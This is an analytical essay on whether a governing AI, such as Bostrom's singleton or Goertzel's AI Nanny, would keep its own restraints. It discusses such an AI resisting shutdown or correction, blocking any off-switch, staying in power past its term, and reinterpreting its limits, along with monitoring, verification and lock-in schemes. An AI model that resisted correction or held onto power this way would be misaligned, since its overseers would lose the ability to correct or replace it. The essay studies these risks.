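# Could an AI that governs for human welfare be trusted to keep its own restraints on development?

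## What a governing AI is and which restraints it would have to keep

A governing AI is an AI system that holds final authority over a society, or over what technology anyone may develop, and that its makers intend to act for human welfare. No such system exists. Writers on the far future have discussed versions of it since at least the early 2000s, often in response to the worry that dangerous technologies, including more powerful AI, may become so cheap and easy to build that ordinary governments cannot keep them from careless or hostile people. An AI with superhuman intelligence that could monitor every laboratory might be able to prevent this.

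Suppose a governing AI finds that a laboratory is about to train a system more capable than the AI, and shuts the project down. It can do so because it sees what the laboratory is doing and nobody can overpower it. Some years later, a few engineers come to suspect that the governing AI has been increasing its own intelligence, which its builders had forbidden. No one has the power to stop the governing AI as it stopped the laboratory, and it would prevent the engineers from building any tool strong enough to challenge it. Whether the builders' rule still holds therefore depends on the governing AI itself.

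AI company leaders now publicly disagree about how much authority to give such systems. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that rival executives were resisting the view, which her sources called common inside Anthropic, that humanity should give up some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected that account of his views the same day. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes him as writing that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes".

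The dispute is about *handover*, the deliberate transfer of governing decisions from humans to AI systems that people believe will serve human interests. Astral Codex Ten's *Against Against Handover* separates this from "successionism", the view that AIs should take over from humans even at the cost of human lives and interests. Handover has two parts, and one can happen without the other. According to the forum post *three thoughts on civilisational handoff*, Daniel Kokotajlo distinguishes handing over trust, where AIs could ruin people and people rely on them not to, from handing over decisions, where AIs actually make the choices. A governing AI like the one in the laboratory story would have received both.

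### Bostrom's singleton

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses a more general term, "singleton", for the kind of world order that such a system would create. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Its powers include preventing any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and exerting effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. The power to prevent threats causes the trouble in the laboratory story, because it covers a challenge from the people whom the singleton is supposed to serve as well as an attack by an aggressor.

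The concept of a singleton is wider than world government, and much wider than AI. A democratic world republic or a world dictatorship could be a singleton. A friendly superintelligent machine would be one if it were so powerful that no other entity could threaten it or block its plans. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach. A singleton also doesn't have to be monolithic or heavy-handed. Its inhabitants might choose its goals through elected representatives, and a machine singleton might enforce a few background conditions, such as security, and otherwise be almost undetectable in daily life.

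All singletons have in common the ability to solve global coordination problems. In a coordination problem of this sort, several independent parties would all be better off if everyone held back, but none of them can afford to hold back alone. Two rival states may both prefer mutual disarmament to an expensive standoff, and both keep arming, because each fears being the only one without weapons. An agency that can stop both of them removes the fear. Besides arms races, Bostrom names three other problems that a good singleton could solve:

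- a race to colonise space that would burn up resources which everyone shares, an outcome that the economist Robin Hanson's model predicts where no singleton exists;
- extreme inequality, where one state, group or person gains a decisive technological lead and uses it against the rest;
- evolutionary pressures that push a population towards a dystopian condition which nobody chose.

Bostrom thinks Earth-originating intelligent life will more likely than not eventually form some type of singleton, and that surveillance and other security technologies might make one perpetually stable. He also warns that if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad with it. His paper explains what a singleton is and could do, but does not set out the rules that a machine in that position would have to obey.

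### Goertzel's AI Nanny

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel did write such rules down in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), which proposes a machine that would guard humanity for a fixed period and then hand over control. The machine would hold off the Singularity, the point at which machine intelligence far beyond the human level transforms the world in ways nobody can foresee, until people have worked out how to bring it about safely. Goertzel compares it to a nanny, who watches over children while they grow up and then goes away. He calls the idea odious, but puts it in the same category as government, an offensive thing that human nature makes necessary.

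The Nanny would have general intelligence "somewhat above the human level", meaning roughly as far above humans as humans are above apes. It would be connected to worldwide surveillance systems, online and in the physical world. It would control a massive force of robots and have links to robot factories, self-driving cars and the automation systems of homes and buildings. Its architecture would contain an explicit set of goals and a mechanism that selects the actions it calculates will best achieve them.

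Goertzel's case for trying to build it rests on five premises:

1. Nobody can practicably halt the exponential advance of technology.
2. As technology advances, individuals and small groups can do greater damage with less intelligence and fewer resources.
3. Humans will be less and less able to monitor technology worldwide and head off the most dangerous events.
4. An AI Nanny is a significantly easier thing to build than a technology that would launch a full Singularity with a predictably high chance of going well.
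5. A permanent or very long constraint on new technology is undesirable.

Goertzel considers the first four to be empirical claims that are likely but not certain, and the fifth a value judgement. Others have disputed the fourth. *Nanny AI*, by TerminalAwareness and Dixon-Luinenburg, reports that Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon suggested a safe Nanny would require solving most or all of the problems of building a fully "Friendly" superintelligence, in which case the shortcut would save little work. Goertzel thinks one party could install the machine without anyone else's permission, or the most powerful governments could do it by cooperating more closely than they do today.

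His seven preprogrammed goals form a single list but differ in whom they bind. A *restraint on others* is a limit the governing AI enforces on what people, states or other AI systems may develop. A *restraint on itself* limits the governing AI's own goals, intelligence, powers or term of rule. Any other goal is a welfare duty, a benefit the governing AI is supposed to deliver.

| Goal, in Goertzel's order | Kind | What it limits |
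|---|---|---|
| Strong inhibition against changing its preprogrammed goals | Restraint on itself | Its goals |
| Strong inhibition against changing its general intelligence rapidly | Restraint on itself | Its intelligence |
| Mandate to pass control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years | Restraint on itself | Its term of rule |
| Mandate to help end disease, involuntary death and scarcity of common resources such as food, water and housing | Welfare duty | Nothing directly |
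| Mandate to stop the development of technologies that would threaten its pursuit of its other goals | Restraint on others | What anyone else may build |
| Strong inhibition against actions with results that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew in advance | Restraint on itself | Its powers |
| Mandate to be open-minded when thoughtful humans suggest that it is misinterpreting its goals | Restraint on itself | Its reading of its goals |

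So only one goal is to stop dangerous technology, and five of the other six restrain the AI itself. Those five are worded more loosely than it may look. Three are strong inhibitions, and none is an absolute ban. A system that chooses actions by calculating how well they serve its goals would plausibly weigh an inhibition against other goals, and a large enough gain elsewhere might outweigh it. The limit on intelligence applies only to rapid change, so it allows slow growth. Goertzel calls the figure of 200 years somewhat arbitrary. *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), the journal version of his argument, also considers a Nanny designed to forestall the Singularity forever, which would abandon the fifth premise.

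The goals also depend on one another. The Nanny must stop any technology that threatens its pursuit of its other goals, so what it must stop depends on how it interprets those goals. On a literal reading, it would have to prevent people from building an off-switch for it, because an off-switch would threaten every goal it has. The 200-year term creates the same problem, because somebody has to build the more intelligent successor, and the Nanny exists to stop projects to build an AI more intelligent than itself. Goertzel describes his sketch as highly simplified, and it doesn't specify who would build the successor or how the Nanny would tell the permitted project from a forbidden one.

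### Breaking, reinterpreting and repealing a restraint

The Nanny could still be in charge in year 201 for at least three reasons, and each calls for a different judgement.

The Nanny may have broken the restraint by keeping control after its term ran out, even though a suitable successor was ready and nobody doubted what the mandate meant.

The Nanny may also have reinterpreted the restraint. For example, it may have passed control in year 199 to a slightly more intelligent copy of itself and now treat the mandate as fulfilled. The goal's wording would be unchanged since launch, but it would no longer have its intended effect. Other items on the list also leave room for interpretation. Someone must decide how fast "rapidly" is and estimate what a strong majority would oppose if it knew. Since nobody holds that vote, the Nanny makes the estimate. Goertzel grants that the machine might misread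 its goals, including the goal of being open-minded about whether it has misread them.

The remaining possibility is lawful repeal, in which people with the authority to do so launched the Nanny again after two centuries, with the hard problems still unsolved. Goertzel suggests this himself, perhaps with a more sophisticated condition for ceding control the next time. Such a repeal would not be a failure of restraint, just as amending a constitution does not breach it. But the seven goals do not specify which body may repeal them. An observer in year 201 would have to judge whether the population had genuinely consented after living for two hundred years under surveillance by the system asking for its consent.

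### Drift, correction, lock-in and verification

*Value drift* is a gradual, unauthorised change in a system's aims or in how it interprets them. For example, the Nanny has a duty to help end involuntary death. It might apply this duty first to fatal diseases, then to traffic accidents, and later to mountaineering, because climbers do not intend to die. Someone who compared each year's conduct with the previous year's might never find a change worth objecting to.

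A goal-directed agent has a reason to protect its present goals from drift, because an agent with changed goals would serve the present ones worse. This tendency, *goal preservation*, would help a Nanny to stay as its designers made it, whether they designed it well or badly. It therefore works against *corrigibility*, the property of accepting correction, replacement or shutdown by authorised people. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) gives goal preservation as the reason why corrigibility is hard to guarantee in capable agents. It also distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to legitimate authority, from a submissive one, which follows any instruction, including malicious ones. A Nanny that obeyed anyone who gained access to it would be submissive, and this would not make it safer.

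The usual technical definition of corrigibility goes back to a paper by Nate Soares and colleagues. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) paraphrases it: a corrigible agent shuts down when asked, has no incentive to prevent or cause its shutdown, and otherwise pursues its intended goals as normal. Any successors or sub-agents it builds must also respect shutdown commands, which matters a good deal for a machine whose final duty is to install something more intelligent than itself. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, describes corrigible goals as ones that allow changes "requested through designated channels", and for a governing AI somebody would have to designate the channel and keep it open. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, calls corrigibility the technical counterpart of a constitutional constraint, but one that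 requires a technical guarantee that the people governed can shut the system down, as a legal right to do so is not enough. Goertzel's list contains no shutdown command, and his whole answer is "Oops" when he imagines a critic asking what would happen if somebody spotted a fatal flaw just after launch, too late to undo the mistake.

*Lock-in* is a state in which some important feature of the future has become very unlikely to change. The forum post *what is lock in* includes a definition by the physicist Jess Riedel that builds on Bostrom's term "singleton": if an AI singleton exists and its values do not change over time, those values are locked in. AI could make a political order last longer because, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues, a regime could secure permanent loyalty much more easily from AI supporters than from human ones. A global government without rival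 states might then keep one constitution for an extremely long time. Even if a Nanny kept all seven goals perfectly, it would by design lock in its own rule for up to two centuries, and the handover mandate is there to end that rule. The builders therefore need the restraints to hold for the whole term and the Nanny's rule to stop when the term ends.

*Verification* means establishing, without relying on the system's own statements, that a restraint is in force and will stay in force. Evidence that the Nanny has not raised its intelligence this year would not show that it will refrain next year. That would require evidence of something more durable than good conduct, such as the machine's design or a physical limit on its computing power. Inspectors would also need sources of information that the Nanny does not run, and these may be scarce in Goertzel's scheme, which gives the Nanny worldwide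 surveillance and robots.

### Where the positions part

People can accept all these definitions whether or not they would trust a governing AI to keep its own restraints. Their disagreement is over three questions.

No AI has governed yet, so the evidence on how well accepted limits hold comes from present AI systems, which work under rules, and from human institutions such as central banks and constitutional courts, which have long held delegated power under limits. The two sides disagree about how well that record predicts the behavior of a far more capable machine.

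If outsiders could confirm that a governing AI's restraints were intact and would remain so, trust in it would rest on evidence, much as trust in an arms treaty rests on inspection. Otherwise, people would be relying on the builders' skill at launch and on the machine's own reports afterward.

Some writers would rely on human institutions to correct or remove a governing AI, and others on further AI systems that would watch it. Human overseers may be too slow or know too little. AI overseers bring the risk of *shared error*, in which several supposedly independent systems have the same fault and so fail together.

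## The case that a well-built governing AI would keep its restraints

Critics asked Goertzel why an AI Nanny would keep the goals its builders gave it rather than adopt the goal of becoming an all-powerful dictator. Goertzel asked in reply what would make it selfish or greedy in the first place. He thinks "power corrupts" describes human psychology and is not a general law of intelligent systems. Humans are not designed to pursue a fixed set of goals rationally. A politician who takes office already wants status, money and security for his family, and office gives him new ways to get them. A machine designed to pursue certain goals need not have private wants like these.

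If this is right, one familiar reason to expect rulers to go bad does not apply to a governing AI. This conclusion is fairly modest, because an AI's goals could also change through damage, learning or a botched upgrade. The case for stability needs a reason the AI would resist those changes and a way for it to do so.

### Why an agent would protect its goals

The reason comes from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", by which he meant tendencies that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. The drive to protect one's goals follows in roughly four steps:

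1. A system that pursues goals does better if it understands and improves its own workings, so it has a reason to examine and improve itself.
2. To tell an improvement from a mere change, it must know exactly what it wants. Goals often conflict. A robot that should play both chess and checkers, the example in Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), has to decide how to weigh one against the other. A *utility function*, which gives every outcome a number according to how desirable it is, settles all such conflicts at once.
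3. The system judges every possible action by its present utility function, and changing that function is one possible action.
4. A system with a different function would usually act in ways that score worse by the present one. So the system will usually reject the change, and it will also guard whatever it uses to measure utility.

*Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a page on Omohundro's Self-Aware Systems website, describes a robot that wants only to play chess. If someone tried to make it want to play checkers too, it would resist, even if checkers were the better game, because it would then play less chess.

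The same reasoning applies to restraints, provided that they are among the goals. Suppose someone offers the Nanny a modification that deletes its inhibition against rapidly raising its intelligence. The Nanny still has the inhibition when it judges the offer, so it foresees that the modified machine would raise its intelligence rapidly and counts that against the offer. But it would have no more reason to preserve a restraint that the builders added outside its goals, such as a filter that blocks certain commands, than the chess robot has to preserve a lock on its chessboard. Goertzel was therefore wise to put all five restraints on the Nanny into its list of goals, although the Nanny could keep a goal and still loosen a restraint that is supposed to serve it.

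Omohundro allows that some agents would change their goals. A system that has become very poor might accept payment to adopt goals that promote a marketer's products. A defeated military system would rather be modified, keeping some of its original goals, than be destroyed, and a criminal system might agree to rehabilitation for similar reasons. An agent facing a blackmailer might gain by rewriting itself to hate giving in, if the blackmailer could see the change. All of these agents change their goals because somebody else has power over them. Nobody would have such power over a governing AI, so the supremacy that makes it hard to check would also protect its goals from bargaining and threats.

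### Power without rivals

Omohundro's argument is awkward for defenders of a governing AI because it also implies drives they would not want the AI to have. By the same argument, systems will try to prevent others from harming them and to acquire resources, since more resources make almost any goal easier to achieve. One of Goertzel's critics made exactly this objection to him.

Goertzel replied that Omohundro's arguments are "mainly evolutionary". He said they apply to an AI that competes for survival with systems about as intelligent and powerful as itself. The Nanny would be smarter and more powerful than any human, and its goals would include staying that way for 200 years. The premises of the argument would not hold unless somebody got a rival system past the Nanny's defences or the Nanny met alien minds.

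This reply doesn't seem to answer Omohundro's argument, which starts from the pursuit of goals and doesn't depend on having a competitor. His chess robot isn't competing with anyone to survive. A Nanny with a duty to end the scarcity of food and housing could use more land, energy and computers whether or not a rival wanted them too.

Goertzel could have given a better reply. Omohundro's drives are tendencies that appear unless something counteracts them, and LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* lists as exceptions AIs whose own goals limit their growth and power. The Nanny's inhibitions are meant to be such goals. But then the Nanny's restraint depends on how well the builders worded and weighted those inhibitions, and has little to do with the absence of rivals.

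The absence of rivals may even make matters worse. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, considered AIs that could plausibly threaten humanity but could not be confident of winning. He argued that Omohundro's drives are less dangerous in such cases, because an AI that is less likely to win has less reason to choose conflict over cooperation. A governing AI without rivals would expect to win any conflict with the people it governs, so it would lack this reason to cooperate. Its good conduct would have to come from its goals alone, which makes it more important that those goals survive every change to the AI.

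### Why an agent cannot easily prove its successor safe

An AI that wants to preserve its goals may not be able to. Goertzel considers it a very thorny problem to maintain goals under radical self-improvement, and he avoids the worst of it by forbidding the Nanny to improve itself quickly. Some of the problem remains, because the Nanny is still allowed to grow slowly, will need repairs, and must finally hand the world to an AI more intelligent than itself. Each time, it must decide whether a new system will pursue the right goals.

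A governing AI cannot judge a new system by working out everything that system will do, because it would then already be as capable as the new system. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* illustrates the point with Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997. Its programmers could not predict its moves, but they had good grounds to believe the moves would be aimed at winning, because they understood how it searched through possible continuations of the game. Vingean reflection, named after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, is this kind of abstract reasoning about a mind whose exact choices one cannot foresee. Fallenstein and Soares, in *Vingean Reflection*, treat it as one part of making self-improvement safe. They argue that the first agent's reasoning about its future versions must be reliable even if those versions are far more intelligent.

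Proof would be the most reliable kind of reasoning. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) asked whether an agent could approve building a very similar agent with similar goals, which could approve another, and so on, like tiles repeating across a floor. The most straightforward way to set this up runs into Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, so the difficulty is called the *Löbian obstacle*.

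Let T be a formal system, meaning a set of axioms and rules of proof strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. Let □φ stand for the statement "T proves φ". The obstacle then arises as follows:

1. The first agent takes an action only if it can prove in T that the action will achieve its goal.
2. It considers building a second agent that follows the same rule and uses the same system T, but has more computing power and so can find longer proofs.
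3. The first agent knows that the second will take an action *b* only after proving in T that *b* achieves the goal. It doesn't know which action that will be.
4. To approve the second agent, the first must get from "T proves that *b* achieves the goal" to "*b* achieves the goal", whatever *b* turns out to be. It therefore needs to prove □φ → φ (if T proves φ, then φ is true) for every statement φ of this form.
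5. Löb's theorem says that T can prove □φ → φ only when T can already prove φ itself.
6. So the first agent can vouch for the second agent's proof about an action only if T already proves that this action achieves the goal. It cannot vouch in general for whatever the second agent might prove, and the reason for building the second agent was to find actions that the first could not check in advance.

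A short argument shows why step 5 holds, even though □φ → φ seems like a weak statement. Suppose T proves □φ → φ, and add to T the assumption that φ is false. The enlarged system proves that T does not prove φ. This is equivalent to saying that adding "φ is false" to T produces no contradiction, so the enlarged system has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, only an inconsistent system can do that. Adding "φ is false" to T therefore produces a contradiction, which means that T proves φ.

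The two agents have the same goal and the same standards of proof, but the first cannot prove that those standards are sound. This does not suggest that the second would do anything wrong. A Nanny that insisted on proof would refuse every upgrade, which may sound like a welcome restraint on its intelligence, but it would also refuse to hand over control in year 200. Strictly speaking, it could not even justify staying switched on until tomorrow, because it would also have to trust the proofs of tomorrow's Nanny. *A simple model of the Löbstacle* reproduces this failure in a toy problem, where a sensible sequence of agents ought to continue indefinitely but an agent can fail to trust its successors. The Gödel machine, an older design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving the rewrite beneficial, has the same problem.

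### Partial solutions

One way around the obstacle is to give each successor a slightly weaker formal system. A system T₁₀ can prove that a weaker system T₉ is sound, T₉ can do the same for T₈, and so on. A chain that starts with T₁₀ therefore ends after ten successors. This is unsatisfactory for a machine that should become more capable over time, since each new version can prove less than the one before. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid the obstacle but thought they had only partly addressed the underlying puzzle.

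*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* argues that the difficulty arises only from keeping all the agent's beliefs inside the formal system. An agent that acts on its own proofs already believes, outside the system, that what it proves is true, since it would otherwise have no reason to act on them. If it also believes proofs in the same system from any other source, it can trust its successor. Human mathematicians plausibly trust one another in this way. This means giving up the original hope, though, because the agent's trust rests on a belief it has not proved. The builders would also still need evidence that the successor will reason as they expect.

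Another approach replaces proof with probability. The researcher Stuart Armstrong pointed out that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, and *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) uses this to sketch positive results. In the paper, one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the opportunity. The agents follow updateless decision theory, which recommends the action an agent would have wanted to commit to before learning its situation.

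Their first theorem covers an agent that chooses its responses to all possible observations in a single calculation. If outcomes depend only on how the agent behaves, it never strictly prefers to modify itself, because it could get an equally good result by behaving the same way without the modification. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because an agent that has planned everything at the start never has to trust a later version of itself that will think of something new.

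Their second theorem covers an agent that makes each choice when the time comes. Such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself. They imagine someone who asks an agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, and asks again, telling it that this is the second time. The agent gets $10 if it chooses green twice, $5 if it chooses red twice, and nothing otherwise. If it expects that it probably chose red the other time, it will choose red, because green would probably earn it nothing. To prove that an agent of this kind will not want to modify itself, they have to assume that it never fails to coordinate with itself in this way. They call this assumption "bold and unjustifiable" and try to replace it with narrower ones.

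Even the milder assumption that outcomes depend only on behaviour may be unrealistic for a governing AI, because inspectors might shut the system down over something they read in its code, regardless of what it had done. The system might then gain by rewriting the code. Demski and colleagues say that theorems of this sort are a long way from giving significant practical advice.

The most practical of these ideas takes the decision away from the agent. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes systems that may propose any change to themselves but can make it only if a small, separate program, the *gate*, accepts a proof that the change is safe. A human, a language model or an automatic search can write the proposal and the proof, and none of them needs to be trustworthy, because the gate checks the proof mechanically.

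Amin built an example from a programming language that can alter its own rules. The gate accepts a new rule that makes a number followed by other numbers mean multiplication, so that (2 3 4) gives 24, because there is a proof that existing programs will work as before. It rejects a change that would double every numerical result, because no such proof exists. A software package listed on Reservoir, an index of code for the proof language Lean, applies the method to the logical problem itself. Its gate accepts a stronger theory that proves the original theory consistent, which the original theory provably cannot do. Successors can therefore get stronger instead of weaker, as long as everyone trusts the gate.

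For a governing AI, two difficulties remain. A gate can check only what somebody has stated precisely, and "existing programs give the same results" is a far more precise requirement than "a strong majority of humans would not oppose this". The builders also have to decide whether the gate itself can change. In Amin's example it can, but only if another gate one level up approves, so somebody must still guard the highest gate.

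### Storing values and resetting machines

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) makes the most detailed case for stability, and its case does not depend on proof. It examines how an institution made up of many AI systems could keep the same values for a very long time even if individual systems sometimes changed theirs. It concludes that such an institution could faithfully pursue a wide variety of values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions, stopping only if an outside force stopped it or its own values implied that it should. The second condition allows for a ruler with a fixed term. The paper's examples of values that an institution might preserve include a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction, which is a restraint on others, and a requirement that civilisation make its future decisions democratically.

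Their first mechanism is error-corrected storage. If an institution keeps many copies of the same data, the chance that random damage will alter most of them falls exponentially with the number of copies. Computation can be protected in a similar way by having several pieces of hardware carry out each step and passing the most common answer to the next. This is practical even for huge calculations, since a computation of *w* steps needs a number of operations proportional to *w* log *w*. Keeping copies in many places protects against larger accidents, such as an earthquake that destroys a data centre. With enough copies, only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action could destroy the stored values.

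An institution with advanced AI could store whole minds instead of a written text. These could be emulations of human brains, or AI systems that had spent a long time discussing difficult cases with the founders. The people who wrote the Bible left only words, so nobody can ask them about a dilemma that a new technology has created. But a stored mind that had discussed a thousand examples of fast and slow growth with the Nanny's builders could apply their undefined word "rapidly" to a case that none of them had foreseen.

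Error correction guarantees that a machine stores its data and runs its program correctly, but a correctly running program might still change the machine's values. A governing AI has to learn about the world, and if its values are mixed up with its other beliefs and habits of thought, as they seem to be in humans, learning may shift them. Researchers have already measured goal drift in current models. Goals also depend on concepts, whose meanings can change as the system learns more.

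Finnveden and colleagues therefore want to give the most power to the AI systems that have learned least since their last thorough test. For routine work, the institution would often reset its systems to a state it had already tested. Some jobs, such as scientific research, require long experience, so a system doing one of them could not be reset as often. Copies with much less experience of the subject would supervise it and have to approve each new design or insight. The copies might not understand every detail, but they would only need to recognise something dangerous.

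### Fresh copies and forbidden questions

For a hard or important decision, the institution would start up an unused copy of the original system, tell it only what it needed to know and ask for its judgment. This copy would have had no time to drift. The remaining risk is in the briefing, because a complicated situation can be summarized accurately in many ways, and different summaries might lead to different judgments. The institution would therefore start several copies, give them the facts and arguments in different orders, and let them compare conclusions. The copies could also advise on how to brief further copies.

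This procedure can distinguish drift from a sensible response to new facts, at least in some cases. The institution would have grounds to suspect drift if an accurate summary of an experienced system's reasoning convinced a less informed copy that the system had abandoned a rule the copy never wanted broken, or if the verdict depended on the order in which the copies heard the arguments. Suppose that, after a century in office, the Nanny believes it should stay beyond its term. A copy from its first day could hear the reasons and say whether they would have persuaded the Nanny when it was launched.

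The copies might still disagree, or an argument might corrupt every copy that heard it. In that case the institution could choose an option that was imperfect but clearly not catastrophic, and then keep the argument away from all its systems. More drastically, it could forbid inquiry that might change its values, such as philosophical inquiry, and extend the ban to the rest of the world if it had enough power. At the extreme, it could halt all technological and social change so that it never faced a situation its founders had not considered. Finnveden and colleagues hope that few institutions would refuse philosophical inquiry, and note that an institution that halted technology too early might be unable to leave Earth before the planet became uninhabitable.

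This last mechanism would defeat Goertzel's purpose. The Nanny exists to give people time to work out what kind of Singularity they want, which is a largely philosophical question, and it must be open to suggestions that it has misunderstood its goals. If it shielded itself from unsettling arguments, its values would be safer, but nobody could tell it that it was wrong. The builders would have to decide in advance which arguments should be able to change its mind. Finnveden and colleagues also see this need and suggest that an institution might resist every source of change except a few that it endorsed, such as voting or moral reflection.

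### Five copies and one shared mistake

Finnveden and colleagues also propose majority voting, in which many AI systems with slightly different backgrounds would judge a question independently and the institution would follow the majority. They recommend this to counter drift that is effectively random, and simple arithmetic shows why it works and when it stops working.

Suppose that five copies of a governing AI must decide whether a new technology falls under a ban, and that each has a 10% chance of getting it wrong. The majority is wrong if at least three copies are. If the errors are independent, the chance of this is

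10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.00856,

or about 0.86%. The factors 10 and 5 are the numbers of ways to choose which three or four copies go wrong. Voting has made the institution almost twelve times as reliable as a single copy.

Now add a 2% chance of a shared error that makes all five copies wrong at once. In the other 98% of cases their errors are independent, as before. The chance of a wrong majority rises to 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.00856, or about 2.8%. In a thousand such decisions the institution would make about 28 mistakes instead of 9. Adding copies gives little relief:

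| Number of copies | Chance of a wrong decision, independent errors only | Chance of a wrong decision, with a 2% shared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 11.8% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 4.7% |
| 5 | 0.86% | 2.8% |
| 11 | 0.03% | 2.03% |

An institution can't bring its error rate below 2%, however many copies it consults, because the copies share an error. If their errors were independent, it could make mistakes as rare as it liked by consulting more.

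Agreement among the copies also becomes a poor guide to whether they are right. If all errors were independent, five copies would be unanimously wrong only once in 100,000 decisions, so a unanimous verdict would almost certainly be correct. With the shared error, about 3.3% of unanimous verdicts are wrong, compared with about 2.1% of split ones. A split vote at least rules out the shared error. An institution that reviewed only split verdicts would miss most of its mistakes.

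Copies of one original system are likely to share faults. Finnveden and colleagues consider independence a fair assumption for small hardware errors but not for larger-scale interference, and they would vary the copies' backgrounds and briefings to make them less alike. Varied briefings would not help if the original had misunderstood its goals. If the builders had accidentally taught the Nanny that only a doubling of intelligence within a day counts as "rapid", every copy would read the rule that way, whatever briefing it received. Resets would not help either, since they would restore the original mistake.

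### What the argument assumes

The institution in *AGI and Lock-in* can take all these precautions because its military and economic dominance is uncontested. It can produce any number of loyal AI systems, and it uses them for every task its survival depends on. Finnveden and colleagues show that it could, if necessary, assign one AI to watch each person. In 2022, hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain, or more, rented for about $10 an hour. At that price, round-the-clock surveillance would cost some $88,000 per person per year, but they expect computing to become much cheaper and society much richer. They doubt that the institution would need to go so far. It might only have to prevent people from acquiring extremely destructive weapons and from founding colonies beyond its reach. It could crush any revolution and still allow people to change the system by voting.

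The institution might also have to ban AI systems better than its own, because its inspectors could fail to understand a much more capable machine. Never improving its own AI would make its internal checks easier too, since the systems that run the tests would always be at least as competent as the systems they examine and could recognise any plan those systems could devise. The limits on its own AI and on everyone else's would then support each other, at least until it installed a more intelligent successor.

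The argument depends above all on people being able to solve the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI pursue the goals its makers intend. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has done so, but they think lock-in requires solving only a simpler version. The AI would need only roughly human ability, its values would have to be close to the founders' but not identical, and a dominant institution could use very slow and expensive methods of inspection because no competitor would be rushing it. They believe this version can probably be solved with enough time and investment. Goertzel's Nanny would be a harder case because it would be more intelligent than humans.

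They also claim only that stable institutions are feasible, and say little about how likely anyone is to build one. They consider their arguments about storage and defence against outsiders solid. They know of no way to identify and exclude every possible source of drift, so they are less certain that AI systems would keep pursuing the stored values. Still, they think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate drift from within if it wanted to. They are most confident about a civilisation that lasts for millions of years on Earth, partly because it could stay stable by stagnating completely. If nobody solves alignment in time, they think misaligned AI systems are more likely to end up ruling the world than human politics is to carry on as usual. Such systems could use the same backups, resets and votes to preserve goals that no human had chosen.

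## The case that its restraints would loosen even if it stayed well-meaning

The Nanny's restraints could weaken even if its builders solve the alignment problem, nobody tampers with it, and it pursues human welfare with the same goals it had at launch. Each restraint is a specific rule about laboratories, intelligence or years in office. An AI with unchanged goals might come to apply that rule differently, or conclude that some other goal outweighs it. It would then be loosening the restraint for the sake of the people the restraint protects, who might well be grateful.

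### A ban that rests on an estimate

A governing AI might ban a technology solely because it calculates that the ban will save lives. If that estimate changed enough, the AI would lift the ban even though its values had stayed the same. Suppose a technology would save 10 million lives but carries a small risk of killing all 8 billion people. The expected deaths exceed the lives saved only if the risk is above 0.125% (10 million divided by 8 billion). If the AI puts the risk at 0.2%, the expected loss is 16 million lives, and it keeps the ban. If new research then persuades it that the risk is only 0.1%, the expected loss falls to 8 million, and it lifts the ban.

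These numbers are invented, but nobody could measure a real risk of this kind precisely enough to be sure whether it was above or below the tipping point. The disaster would happen at most once, so there would be no earlier cases to count, and the difference between an estimate of 0.2% and one of 0.1% would come from models and judgment. The ban could also fall without any change in the estimated risk. If a new disease raised the number of lives at stake to 20 million, the tipping point would move to 0.25%, and the original 0.2% risk would no longer be high enough to keep the ban in place.

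Frequent reviews make the ban less safe, because an AI that wrongly keeps it can lift it the next year, but one that wrongly lifts it may be unable to recall the technology once people know how to build it. Suppose the true risk is 0.2%, and each yearly review has a 2% chance of wrongly putting it below the tipping point for lifting the ban. If the reviews err independently, the chance of at least one such mistake within 50 years is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. A careful AI would pool the evidence from all its reviews instead of starting over each year, and it might wait for the estimate to stay low for a decade before acting.

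Even an AI whose estimates were always right could accumulate a large total risk. If it approved a hundred technologies like this one, each with a 0.1% risk of killing everyone, it would stand to save a billion lives, but the total risk would be about 9.5%. The AI would judge this worthwhile because the expected loss, roughly 760 million lives, is smaller than the number saved, but I suspect most of the people it governs would refuse to take that risk.

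A defender can answer that the AI should also count the generations that extinction would prevent. Including 800 billion future people lowers the tipping point to about a hundredth of its former level. This makes the ban much sturdier, but it also makes it depend on a guess about how many people will ever live.

The alternative is to build the ban in as a fixed rule that applies regardless of the calculation's result. Philosophers call such rules deontological. In 2011 a commenter called jimrandomh recommended one for the Nanny's limit on itself, in the discussion below Althaus (2011), *LINK*, a LessWrong post presenting the proposal. He thought a time-limited ban on self-improvement was probably a good safeguard, but only for a fairly short period, as a step in development and testing. The "strong inhibitions" on Goertzel's list are weaker than a fixed rule.

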